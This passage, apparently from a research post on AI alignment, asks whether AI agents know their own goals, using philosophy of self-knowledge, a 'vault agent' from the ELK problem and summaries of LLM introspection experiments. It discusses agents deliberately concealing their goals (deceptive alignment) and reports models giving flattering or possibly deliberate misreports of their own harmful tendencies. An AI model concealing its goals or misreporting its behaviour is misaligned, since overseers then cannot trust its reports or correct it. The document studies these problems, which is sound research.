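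Xu's thesis on Anscombe distinguishes Anscombe's claim that agents know what they are intentionally doing from her claim that they know this without observation. Premise 2 requires only that the agent have the knowledge, however it was acquired.

But Anscombe also pointed out that an action has many descriptions, and the agent may know it under only some of them. A man pumping poisoned water into a house's cistern knows that he is pumping. If he doesn't know the water is poisoned, he doesn't know that he is poisoning the people inside, so he isn't poisoning them intentionally. Similarly, if the vault agent is unaware that it is keeping a diamond on camera, a follower of Anscombe can say that it doesn't do so intentionally. That preserves the link between intention and knowledge, but it doesn't help the owner, who still wants to know what is steering the agent towards the picture.

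Anscombe's claim is also about acting for reasons, which the encyclopedia contrasts with the merely purposive behaviour of other animals. A spider mends its web for a purpose, but we don't infer that it knows what the purpose is. If the vault agent is more like the spider, Anscombe gives us no reason to expect it to have a belief about its purpose, and if asked what that purpose is, its honest answer might be "I don't know."

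Donald Davidson offered a counterexample to the claim even for people. A man is writing with enough carbon paper to make ten copies. He doesn't know whether all ten are coming out, but if they are, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Some of Anscombe's defenders reply that he does know he is making ten copies, since someone can be in the middle of doing a thing without being sure of finishing it on the first attempt. *Practical Knowledge*, a commentary on the relevant part of her book, concludes, against Anscombe, that doing something intentionally does not strictly require knowing that one is doing it.

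This dispute matters less for goals than for actions. Davidson's man knows that he is *trying* to make ten copies, and a question about an agent's goal is only about what the agent is trying to do. A vault agent could answer such a question correctly even if it wasn't sure whether the camera still worked.

### Getting the reasons wrong

More troublingly, people may give sincere but false answers when asked why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everybody denied its influence when asked about it directly, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

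As Nisbett and Wilson admit, some of these people may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. An experiment Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows is less open to that objection and gives a better idea of where the wrong answers come from. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied whether the applicant was described as attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each participant rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then estimated how much each of the five factors had influenced each rating. The experimenters could calculate the real influence by comparing average ratings with and without each factor.

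They also asked a group of observers, who never saw the file, to guess how such factors would affect their judgement of somebody.

| Rating | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between participants' reports and real influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

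The participants were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real influence. On the other three ratings, neither group did much better than chance. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that the participants relied on the same commonsense theories as the observers about what influences what, rather than looking inward, and so were accurate when those theories were correct.

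If the vault agent's beliefs about itself came from a similar source, honesty wouldn't help the owner much. The participants in this experiment were presumably sincere, but they gave nearly the same answers as outsiders. The agent might have picked up the common theory that things which guard vaults are trying to protect what is inside. The direct translator and the human simulator would then both reply "I was protecting the diamond", and telling them apart wouldn't help the owner learn the agent's actual goal.

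However, Nisbett and Wilson were studying knowledge of causes. They grant that people know more than observers do about their own evaluations and plans, and that someone may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. They also say that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies don't show that people could never be accurate. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tests knowledge of what caused a decision, so it can't discredit introspection of the decision itself. A shopper can know that she is looking for the best pair without knowing why the pair on the right seemed best.

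Much therefore depends on whether the vault agent's goal is more like the shopper's aim or the position of the stockings. The agent's reward model might be part of how it understands its own task. Or it might influence every choice, as the position of the stockings did, without being part of what the agent believes about itself.

### Reading one's own mind

In *How we know our own minds*, Peter Carruthers (2009) rejects even the concession about intentions. He argues that we learn about our own attitudes with the same capacity we use to read other people's minds. In his view, we can introspect what we perceive and picture, but we work out our attitudes by fast, unconscious interpretation. Part of his evidence is that people often confabulate, sincerely attributing attitudes to themselves that they don't have.

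If Carruthers is right, Anscombe was wrong to think that we know our intentions without anything like observation. But we might still know them, because an interpreter with good evidence is often right, and most of us have far more evidence about ourselves than about anyone else.

If the vault agent had to interpret its own training record to learn its goal, it would face the same ambiguity as its owner. Before the theft, the honest reporter would pass on the agent's best guess, which might well be "I protect the diamond." After watching a thief walk out, the agent would have better evidence, and the reporter might say "I seem to care only about the picture," but the diamond would already be gone. An agent that couldn't attribute mental states would have no belief about its goal before or after the theft, and the reporter could only say that it didn't know.

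But if the agent could perceive some of its own deliberation, its interpretation might be better than anyone else's. It might notice, for example, that it only ever imagined what the camera would show. Whether an agent can perceive its deliberation depends on how it works, and we can't settle that with a general theory of human self-knowledge.

### Intending as a kind of believing

Other philosophers have tried to make belief part of having a goal. Paul Grice noticed that it is peculiar to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." People also usually announce an intention by saying "I'm going to do it", which sounds just like a prediction. One explanation is that intending to do something involves believing that you will. Lewis's theorem is a problem for a different idea, which connects desire to beliefs about what is good.

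The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares versions of this idea defended by Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya. Harman originally treated an intention as a conclusion of reasoning about what to do. Velleman's early view was that intentions are self-fulfilling expectations. He argued that we want to understand what we are doing, so expecting to do something gives us a motive to do it. Setiya, like Harman in his later work, holds that an intention is a belief about what one is doing or going to do, and that this belief can guide action. An attraction of these theories is that they explain why it is irrational to intend two things that you know you can't do together, since you would have to believe that you will do both.

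On a theory of this kind, once the vault agent intends to stand by, it believes that it will, and the honest reporter can tell the owner so. Some versions include the agent's reason in the content of the belief. The reporter could then add "because that will keep a diamond on camera", which would answer the owner's question.

Michael Bratman, whose theory treats intentions as plans, has several objections. The simplest is about a man who intends to post some bills on his way to work but knows he is forgetful, and so doesn't believe he will post them. Harman and Velleman can reply that the man intends only to *try*, but he may not believe he will remember even to try. Another reply is that belief comes in degrees, and that forming the intention makes him more confident than he would otherwise be.

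Bratman also argues that Velleman's theory implies that too many beliefs can motivate us. If we tend to do whatever we expect to do, then expecting to trip over a step should motivate us to trip over it.

The belief theory faces a further difficulty about means and ends. Bratman's *Intention, belief, and instrumental rationality* (2010) begins with the requirement that someone who intends an end, and believes that they must intend some means to achieve it, should either intend the means or give up the end. Defenders of the belief theory hope to derive this requirement from a similar demand that beliefs be consistent. Suppose the vault agent intends to keep the camera running and believes that this requires changing the battery tonight. Predicting that it will change the battery would be enough to make its beliefs consistent. But rationality seems to demand that it *intend* to change the battery,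 and the theory has to explain why predicting it isn't enough.

None of these objections describes an agent that is ignorant of its goal. The forgetful man knows what he intends to do with the bills. But if Bratman is right about him, someone can have an intention without the belief that the theory requires, so we can't use that requirement to establish premise 2.

Even if the theory is correct, it covers less than the owner wants to know. An intention is usually about a course of action, and until a thief turns up with a photograph, the agent may have no intention about how to respond. On an ordinary night it might believe "I am going to lock the door" and "I am going to re-aim the camera." An agent that wanted to protect the diamond could correctly believe both. The two agents could have different preferences all along without any current intention that reveals the difference.

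### Planning ahead and hiding a goal

Perhaps a sufficiently capable agent has to know its goal to pursue it. Suppose the vault agent is considering taking the camera down to clean it. Whether this is a good idea depends on whether the agent will put the camera back, so the agent has to predict its own later choice. An agent that plans over hundreds of steps has to make many such predictions, and knowing what it wants seems the natural way to make them.

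It isn't the only way. Let $a_1$ be the agent's action now and $a_2$ its action later, and let $u(a_1, a_2)$ be how highly it ranks the result. If the agent knows what each pair of actions will lead to, it can score its first action by

$$\text{score}(a_1) = \max_{a_2} u(a_1, a_2).$$

The agent will later choose the action $a_2$ that gives the maximum, provided its ranking doesn't change, so the calculation includes a correct prediction of the agent's own behaviour. The agent makes this prediction by using $u$ again, without needing a belief about what $u$ favours or about having a ranking at all. Chess programs look ahead in much the same way, working out their own future moves as well as their opponent's without representing themselves as trying to win.

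The planning argument does apply to an agent that predicts its later choices from a description of its aims. It might do this because working through every future choice would take too long, whereas "I will do whatever keeps a diamond on camera" lets it predict most of them quickly. Even then, a description of its habits, such as "I put the camera back when I have finished with it," might work nearly as well.

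The argument from concealment is better. An agent that deliberately hides its goal has to work out which actions would give it away, so it must represent what the owner currently thinks it wants, what the owner would think after seeing a given action, and how both differ from what it does want. Such an agent has the belief that premise 2 requires. The honest reporter would say something like "I want a diamond on camera, and I have been acting as though I wanted the diamond safe." Deceptive alignment, the case many safety researchers fear most, involves this kind of concealment, so premise 2 looks most secure there.

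An agent can hide its goal without doing so deliberately. A stick insect escapes birds by looking like a twig, but it doesn't need to represent the resemblance, because natural selection removed the insects that looked less like twigs. Similarly, if people penalised every output that hinted at an interest in pictures during training, the agent might come to avoid such outputs out of habit. An agent might also keep track of a particular act that the owner mustn't discover, such as swapping the diamond for a fake, without having any general view about its goal.

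The agent may have nothing to hide. Both goals call for the same actions while the camera works, so the agent could complete training without ever representing the difference between them.

The functional arguments therefore cover agents that deliberately conceal an aim and planners that predict themselves from a description of their aims. They do not cover thermostats, chess programs, bundles of habits, or any agent that ranks outcomes with a reward model but has no beliefs about that model. In the last case, the honest reporter would say "I don't know" or repeat whatever account of itself the agent had picked up from elsewhere. Such an agent is less dangerous than a deceiver in that it is not plotting against anybody, but it would still let the thief take the diamond.

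### Answering by looking outward

The arguments so far have mostly treated self-knowledge as finding out about something inside oneself. A third position, which descends from a remark by Gareth Evans, is that we usually learn what we think by looking at the world. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one, rather than searching your mind for the belief. Richard Moran calls this feature of self-knowledge "transparency".

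Byrne turns the remark into a rule: *if p, believe that you believe that p*. The rule would not work for other people's beliefs, because a coin's being in my pocket is no reason to think that Pam believes it is there. It can hardly go wrong in one's own case, because anyone who applies it on taking *p* to be true already believes *p*, even if *p* is false. Byrne thinks this explains both why we can know our own beliefs by a method that doesn't work for anyone else's and why we are so reliable about them. He stresses that one can have the first advantage without the second.

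For goals, the corresponding method is to answer "What do I want?" by asking what is desirable. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich object that no question about the world can replace a question such as "What do you want to do?" Byrne responds that people who have one of our ways of knowing our own minds seem to have the others too. If these abilities were separate, we would expect to meet people who knew their beliefs in the ordinary way but had to infer that they had an itch from their scratching, and we never seem to. This is a reason to look for a single account of how humans know their beliefs and desires, but it wouldn't show that the two kinds of self-knowledge occur together in an agent with a different design.

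The rule for desire also lacks the guarantee that the rule for belief has. In *Knowing Our Desires*, Ashwell attributes to Byrne the view that we infer our desires from our judgements of value, and gives cases where the two don't match. Lying on the couch, she judges that exercise is valuable but knows she doesn't want to do any. She can also want another drink while judging it a bad idea. Byrne replies to the second case that calling the drink valuable need only mean that there is something to be said for it. But this makes the first problem worse, because more things then count as valuable without being desired. For example, there is something to be said for burning the family photographs on a cold night, but she has no desire to do that.

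Ashwell suggests that the method works better with appearances of value than with judgements. The drink *looks* good to her although she judges that it isn't, and exercise doesn't look good although her doctor has convinced her that it is. But she also doubts this proposal, because what looks good to us may match what we like better than what we are motivated to get. And if desirability seemed to belong to the objects themselves, young children should assume that everyone wants the same things, yet they understand that people's desires differ before they understand that people's beliefs do. She concludes that we have to attend to ourselves as well as to the world. *Introspection, transparency, and desire* defends a purely outward-looking method, so the question remains open.

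An outward-looking vault agent would compare a safe diamond with a diamond on camera and ask which was more desirable. If it used the reward model that chooses its plans, it would rank the diamond on camera higher, and the honest reporter would correctly say "I want a diamond on camera." But the agent may also have learned from people what a vault guard ought to value. If it answered from that knowledge, the reporter would say "I want the diamond safe." Someone persuaded by their dentist that flossing is desirable might make the same mistake and conclude that they want to floss. Both of the reporter's answers would be honest, because each would report what the agent believed about itself.

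On this view, the agent might have no belief about its goal until somebody asked. A method that only read out the agent's existing beliefs would then find nothing, even if the agent could quickly work out the right answer. To get that answer, the owner would need a method that made the agent consider the question using the same reward model that it uses to act.

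## Experiments on what language models know about their own goals

Researchers can test premise 2 by giving a language model a preference. They fine-tune the model (train it further on a set of examples) until its choices follow a pattern they picked. Then, in a new conversation without the examples, they ask the model what it prefers. They know the correct answer, so they can score the reply.

A correct reply supports premise 2, at least for that preference. An incorrect reply is harder to interpret, because the model may have no belief about its preference or have a correct belief that it doesn't express.

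### Models that describe their own training

In an early experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of preferring risky options that never described the preference in words (*Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, 2024). The model could then describe itself in sentences such as "I take risky options". Models could also learn and report different policies for different characters, or a policy that applied only when the prompt contained a particular string of text.

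The group's 2025 paper, *Tell me about yourself*, added a game called Make Me Say, which gives the model something closer to a goal in the ordinary sense. The model talks to a user who doesn't know about the game, and it wins if the user says a target word, such as "ring". The model must not say the word itself, and the user must not work out what the word was. "What word do you want the user to say?" is then a real question about the model's goal, because the model has learned to steer somebody towards an outcome.

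In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the group's experiments on models with public weights. They classed all of their larger fine-tunes' answers as self-aware in the risk experiment, and 82% in an experiment on a model that had learned to write insecure code. In Make Me Say, the figures were 72% and 68% for two target words. The goal question was the hardest, but the models were not just guessing, since one version of it asks the model to pick from ten words and a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

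Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same answers by adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity instead of fine-tuning its weights. The patterns for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and neither worked well in the other experiment. These models seem to have learned about themselves separately for each task, rather than gaining a general ability to observe their own preferences.

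"Risk or safety?" is an easy question in that it has only two answers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers instead. They made up 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth buying a condo and Thor buying a refrigerator. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each character. The character chose whichever option had the higher total

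$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $x_i$ is the option's score on it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appeared in the examples.

They then had each model make new choices and used a regression to estimate the weights those choices implied. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

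| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's choices and the weights it was meant to learn | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The model's reports and its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports by the model before fine-tuning and choices after it | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports and choices, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

This result is convincing because the weights were random. Nobody could guess from common sense that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and the third row confirms that the original models couldn't either. For the last row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports about half of the characters and tested it on the other half. The best figure that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

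The same practice improved reports about preferences that nobody had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This improvement is harder to interpret, because if a model has ordinary ideas about which cereal Jean Valjean would like, those ideas could influence both its choices and its reports without the model knowing anything about how it chooses.

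### Correct reports that don't depend on the preference

Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspected. Fine-tuning a model on risky choices might make it take risks and, separately, teach it the fact "I am risk-seeking". Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing, because the training produces the correct report without the preference causing it. If such a model stopped taking risks, it would still describe itself as a risk-taker.

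Premise 2 is compatible with some of this, since a stored fact of this kind is still a correct belief that an honest reporter would pass on. But the fact can go out of date, and it may not cover situations unlike those in training, which are the ones the owner worries about most.

There is some evidence that models' self-descriptions can track changes in their behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The models rated themselves as more harmful than before, then as less harmful after further training improved their behaviour. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia and weaker in models fine-tuned on code. This doesn't rule out causal bypassing, since the further training could have replaced the stored description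 at the same time as it changed the behaviour.

### Acting on a preference before being able to report it

Researchers can test whether a report depends on the preference by looking for mechanisms involved in both the choice and the report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did this with Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used the same kind of task, with characters such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. They kept each model's original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to its layers.

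Let $p$ be the weights the model is supposed to learn, $\hat{p}$ the weights its choices imply, and $\tilde{p}$ the weights it reports. Atkinson and colleagues measured decision performance as the correlation between $\hat{p}$ and $p$, and faithfulness as the correlation between $\hat{p}$ and $\tilde{p}$. A model that had learned the wrong preferences could therefore still be faithful if it reported them accurately. The researchers compared two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in the same training run.

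| Saved copy | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1000 the model already chose much as the characters should, but when asked how it chose, it gave five confident numbers that had little relation to its choices. Between the two checkpoints it was trained only to make decisions, not to report on them. So, at least in this model, a preference drove choices well before the model could report it.

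When Atkinson and colleagues compared models of different sizes, every model learned to choose well, with decision performance of about 0.9, but only the largest then began to report its new preferences accurately. Two of the smaller models ended up with reports that correlated negatively with their choices, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

The researchers next looked at where the network stored the preferences. The large model has 64 layers, which process text in order. When they removed the adapter a few layers at a time, the later checkpoint reacted five or six layers earlier than the first one. The preference information had apparently moved towards the start of the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model already had mechanisms for putting things into words, and that these could use a preference only if it was stored early enough in the network to reach them.

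In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers couldn't report its preferences after ordinary training. It reported them much more accurately when only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers were trained. Training only later layers didn't help, so the improvement wasn't just a result of training fewer weights.

Finally, they checked whether the same parts of the adapter produced both the choices and the reports. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character, with one adapter on top of the early checkpoint and the other on top of the late one. The model made good choices with either adapter, but it reported accurately only with the one on the late checkpoint. The researchers gradually turned each adapter up from off to on and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's output, once for choices and once for reports. They then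 measured how similar the two sets of contributions were, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in proportion.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Layer 38 contributed most to the reports in both groups. It also contributed most to the choices in the accurate reporters, but in the inaccurate ones layer 49 did. This fits the idea that the preference was in the wrong place, because layer 38 runs before layer 49 and can't use anything first computed there. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

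The measure distinguishes the two groups on average, but they overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues warn that a low similarity isn't strong evidence that a particular model's reports are wrong. Not every model showed the delay. In Gemma-4-31B, faithfulness rose together with decision performance in some runs and stayed low throughout in others, which had the gap between acting and reporting but no late recovery.

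The gap was also much smaller in the one run where the researchers let the Qwen model reason in writing before it answered, and faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training. One possible explanation is that text the model has written goes back in at the first layer, so a preference at layer 49 can affect a later report through that text. The model might, for example, consider a few washing machines and work out its preference weights from which ones it favours. This would resemble the outward-looking method that Byrne describes, and it would mean that the early checkpoint could work out an answer it couldn't give immediately.

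The model at checkpoint 1000 may not have known its preferences in the sense of representing the fact that it had them, even though the information was inside it and it used that information to choose, as with latent knowledge. A reporter that passed on the model's beliefs about itself might therefore have had nothing accurate to report. A method that could recover anything that influenced the model's choices would have done better, but it would be finding the preferences directly rather than the model's beliefs about them.

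### Noticing a planted thought

Another way to avoid causal bypassing is to change a model's internal state directly and test whether it detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded the activity pattern associated with a word such as "bread" and added it to a model's activity in an unrelated conversation. He told the model beforehand that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word about 20% of the time. The production models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

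In a second experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an irrelevant word, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had planted the same word in the model's internal activity beforehand, the model more often claimed to have meant it, and sometimes made up a reason. This suggests that the model checks something like a record of what it was about to say. Such a record would give the model knowledge of an intention, though only the intention to say one word.

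Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on two large open models. One detected 54% of injections at the best layer, but it named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they simply told the model in the prompt it was obsessed with something. The models they tested couldn't reliably distinguish this from interference with their internal activity. Both results suggest that models can detect something odd without being able to identify it, which wouldn't help an owner find out a system's goals.

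Lederman and Mahowald also found that when a model denied noticing an injection, its middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, but later layers suppressed this. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap between a model's internal activity and its reports for a pain-like state. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could detect it in the model's activity at the point where its answer formed and train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched controls. A method that relied on what models say by default would miss this information, whereas a solution to ELK might recover it.

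### Self-reports that fit other models just as well

The preferences in the Macbeth and Gregor Samsa experiments were artificial. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied tendencies that models already had. They used nine behavioural evaluations, which tested for behaviours such as sycophancy, reward hacking, lying under pressure and breaking rules while acting as an agent. They tested six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model both with and without reasoning, giving 12 entries in total.

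Each evaluation had many conditions. For sycophancy, a condition was a subject such as law or chemistry, and the researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. They asked the model to predict its rate for each condition and correlated its predictions with the measured rates. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

| What the model saw | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
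| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

The difference in the second row is within the margin of error, so asking a model about itself was not measurably better than asking it about AI agents generally. Other models' predictions about *themselves* correlated better with the target model's behaviour (0.35) than the target model's own predictions did. A model's answers also matched other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, the models seem to have relied on a general theory that an outsider could have used equally well.

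If the models all behaved alike, they might do badly on this test because there would be nothing individual for them to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that the share of measurable variation specific to each model was only about 4% in a test of which academic subjects are hard for models, but about 97% in an evaluation of agents following policies. So models often had plenty to know about themselves. In the agent evaluations, though, even the models given the most information were shown only the start of a long interaction, and predicting the rest may have been hard for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

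Giving a model records of its own past behaviour raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. A different model given the same records reached 0.28. The frontier models' direct self-reports were not detectably better than those of the smaller models.

Asking models about themselves did consistently make their answers more flattering. Where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Some denied that they would ever do such things, so they might have known more about themselves than they admitted. When Blandfort and Pawar asked about AI agents in general, the models gave graded and more accurate answers instead of denials, but these answers fitted other models too. The researchers think the models were mostly holding back general knowledge about AI assistants, though they can't fully rule out that some models were misreporting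 on purpose.

Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour made them better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records. But it also changed how they behaved, so their reports partly described their behaviour before the fine-tuning. Evidently, a stored self-description can start to become outdated while a model is still learning it.

### Following a rule without being able to list it

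A small study found that training a model to follow a rule can make it report that rule less. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients. Another was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded leaving them out. Agarwal then tested both on 100 new dishes.

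| Measure | Before training | After training on recipes | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dishes with none of the five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Avoided ingredients that the model named, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Dishes where it said a chef would use at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The last row suggests that reporting fell because training had taught the models to avoid the words for the ingredients. They had stopped mentioning the ingredients even when asked about somebody else's cooking, and a model that avoids the word "garlic" will have trouble saying that it avoids garlic. Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the 900 recipes made no difference to the score.

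The original model had no such rule to report, so it must have named some of the five ingredients for other reasons, and the fall from 0.48 isn't exactly a loss of self-knowledge. When Agarwal asked the fine-tuned model which ingredients it would use in a dish, its answers predicted its recipes 87.8% of the time. Always guessing the usual outcome for each ingredient would have scored 77.4%, and the best attempt to read the answer from the model's internal activity scored 83.8%. Some of this accuracy could come from knowing the dish, as few people would put soy sauce in a Scandinavian salmon recipe. Still, the model could say what it would do much better than it could state the rule it was following, so an owner who asked only for the rule would have underestimated what the model knew.

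### Why the studies disagree

Plunkett and colleagues found substantial self-knowledge and Blandfort and Pawar found almost none, but they measured different things. Plunkett and colleagues used random preferences, which a model couldn't predict from general knowledge, so any success had to come from what it had learned in fine-tuning. Blandfort and Pawar studied tendencies that arose in ordinary training, many of which are common to AI assistants. A model can predict those common tendencies fairly well from general knowledge, and only a control that removes the model from the question can reveal this. Without that control, the correlation of 0.24 could have been mistaken for modest self-knowledge.

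A second difference is what the model would have to represent. A model that gives weight to noise when choosing between washing machines uses that weight in every comparison, so training might connect it to the model's reports. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a rate of behaviour is different from such a weight. How often a model gives in to users on chemistry questions depends on what it would do in hundreds of separate conversations, and the model need not represent the overall rate in any one of them. A represented goal is more like the weight on noise, because the system uses it when it acts. If a system has only habits and no represented goal, a question about its goal is more like a question about a rate.

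Studies of the same trait can still have conflicting results. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) also examined risk-taking, the subject of the first experiment by Betley and colleagues. The researchers added patterns to the internal activity of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested the models on two gambling games and two personality questionnaires.

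Patterns derived from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed play in none of 40. Patterns derived from the models' own choices changed play in all 16 tests and had little effect on the questionnaires. The researchers could combine the two kinds to make a model describe itself as more cautious while it played more recklessly. Patterns based on instructions to take risks in a particular game seemed to affect both, but most of their effect on play came from cues in the wording, such as a preference for larger numbers.

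Fine-tuning can change many parts of a model together, including whatever produces its self-descriptions, while Kocielnik and colleagues changed one pattern at a time. This could be why self-descriptions followed behaviour in one experiment and not in the other. The models' small size isn't enough to explain the difference, because Bozoukov and colleagues got perfect scores on risk from a model with 9 billion parameters. It may also matter that the patterns from one game kept only about 7% of their strength in the other. Perhaps these models had no general attitude to risk for a questionnaire to measure, which would be a problem for premise 1 before it was one for premise 2.

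### Which experiments are about goals

Few of these experiments asked about goals in the sense that matters to the owner of the vault.

| Experiment | What the model had to report | Type of fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make Me Say, as Bozoukov and colleagues repeated it | The word it wants the user to say | A goal, within a game |
| Plunkett and colleagues; Atkinson and colleagues | How much each attribute matters when it chooses for a character | A preference that guides single choices |
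| Lindsey, on forced answers | Whether it meant to say a word | A momentary intention |
| Agarwal | Which ingredients it avoids | A rule of behaviour |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | How willing it is to take risks | A disposition |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it would behave in various ways | A rate of behaviour |

The most negative results are about behaviour, and a system could know its goal without being able to predict its behaviour. A person can be sure they want to lose weight without knowing how often they will turn down cake. Blandfort and Pawar's findings are therefore weaker evidence against premise 2 than they first appear, but they give a stronger reason not to rely on a model's assurance that it would never do something.

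The positive results also fall short of what premise 2 needs. A model that chooses for Macbeth may treat the weights as facts about Macbeth. If so, its report is closer to an answer about the world than to a statement of its own goals. Make Me Say avoids this problem, but the target word is the only goal of a narrow fine-tune, and the models still missed it in about three answers out of ten. With more complicated goals, even the adapter in *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which was trained to bring out hidden behaviours, didn't get a model to state the objective behind them.

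The vault agent could be at either of the stages that Atkinson and colleagues found: its reports might already be able to draw on its preference for the picture, or that preference might still only guide its actions. To find out which stage their models had reached, the researchers compared each model's reports with the weights that its choices implied. That comparison wouldn't help the vault's owner, because the agent's choices fit both goals as long as the camera works. Checking whether choices and reports rely on the same internal mechanisms doesn't require knowing what the agent prefers, but so far this check can only tell groups of models apart, and the owner has one agent.

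## Whether a method that elicits knowledge must answer questions about goals

Suppose the vault agent knows that it wants the camera to show a diamond, but tells its developers that it wants the diamond to be safe. Under premise 3, the developers have not solved ELK, even if the agent answers all their questions about the world honestly. Whether this conclusion is right depends on how one defines ELK.

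### What the original problem covers

According to Christiano and colleagues, ELK aims to train a model that, when asked a question, never gives an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. They don't limit what the question can be about. So if the agent unambiguously knows its goal, its false reply violates this requirement, and premise 3 is true.

In practice, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* addresses a narrower problem, which is how to get answers to questions that already mean something to a person and would have a clear answer for anyone who understood what was going on. Its questions about the vault all concern "objective properties of the outside world". It leaves out other problems, including how to clarify the concept of agency and how to define honesty, though it predicts that some of these will come up again on the way to a solution.

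The narrow scope suits the intended use of ELK. Christiano and Xu wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to an answer in the forum thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, ARC hopes to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. ELK would help where a model understands something about those actions that people don't. For that purpose, people need to know only what an action will lead to.

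Christiano was concerned that training might produce a competent agent with aims of its own. To avoid this, he looked for ways to "learn what the agent knows" instead of learning the agent itself, so that people could use its knowledge for their own purposes. If this worked, nobody would need to elicit the agent's goals.

Later papers describe the scope of ELK differently. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* defines it as extracting a model's understanding and knowledge "about the world", while *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* includes what a model intends. The latter also offers a partial remedy: making the system state its reasoning about hidden variables in ordinary language, so that people can audit it. But this applies only to knowledge the system can put into words, so the audit would miss a goal that guided the system's actions but that the system couldn't describe.

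### Seven signs that a model knew better

Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together would strongly suggest that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, though they don't define knowledge. The list is for critics who want to show that a proposed method fails. The table applies it to the vault agent, which says it wants the diamond safe when it really wants the camera to show a diamond.

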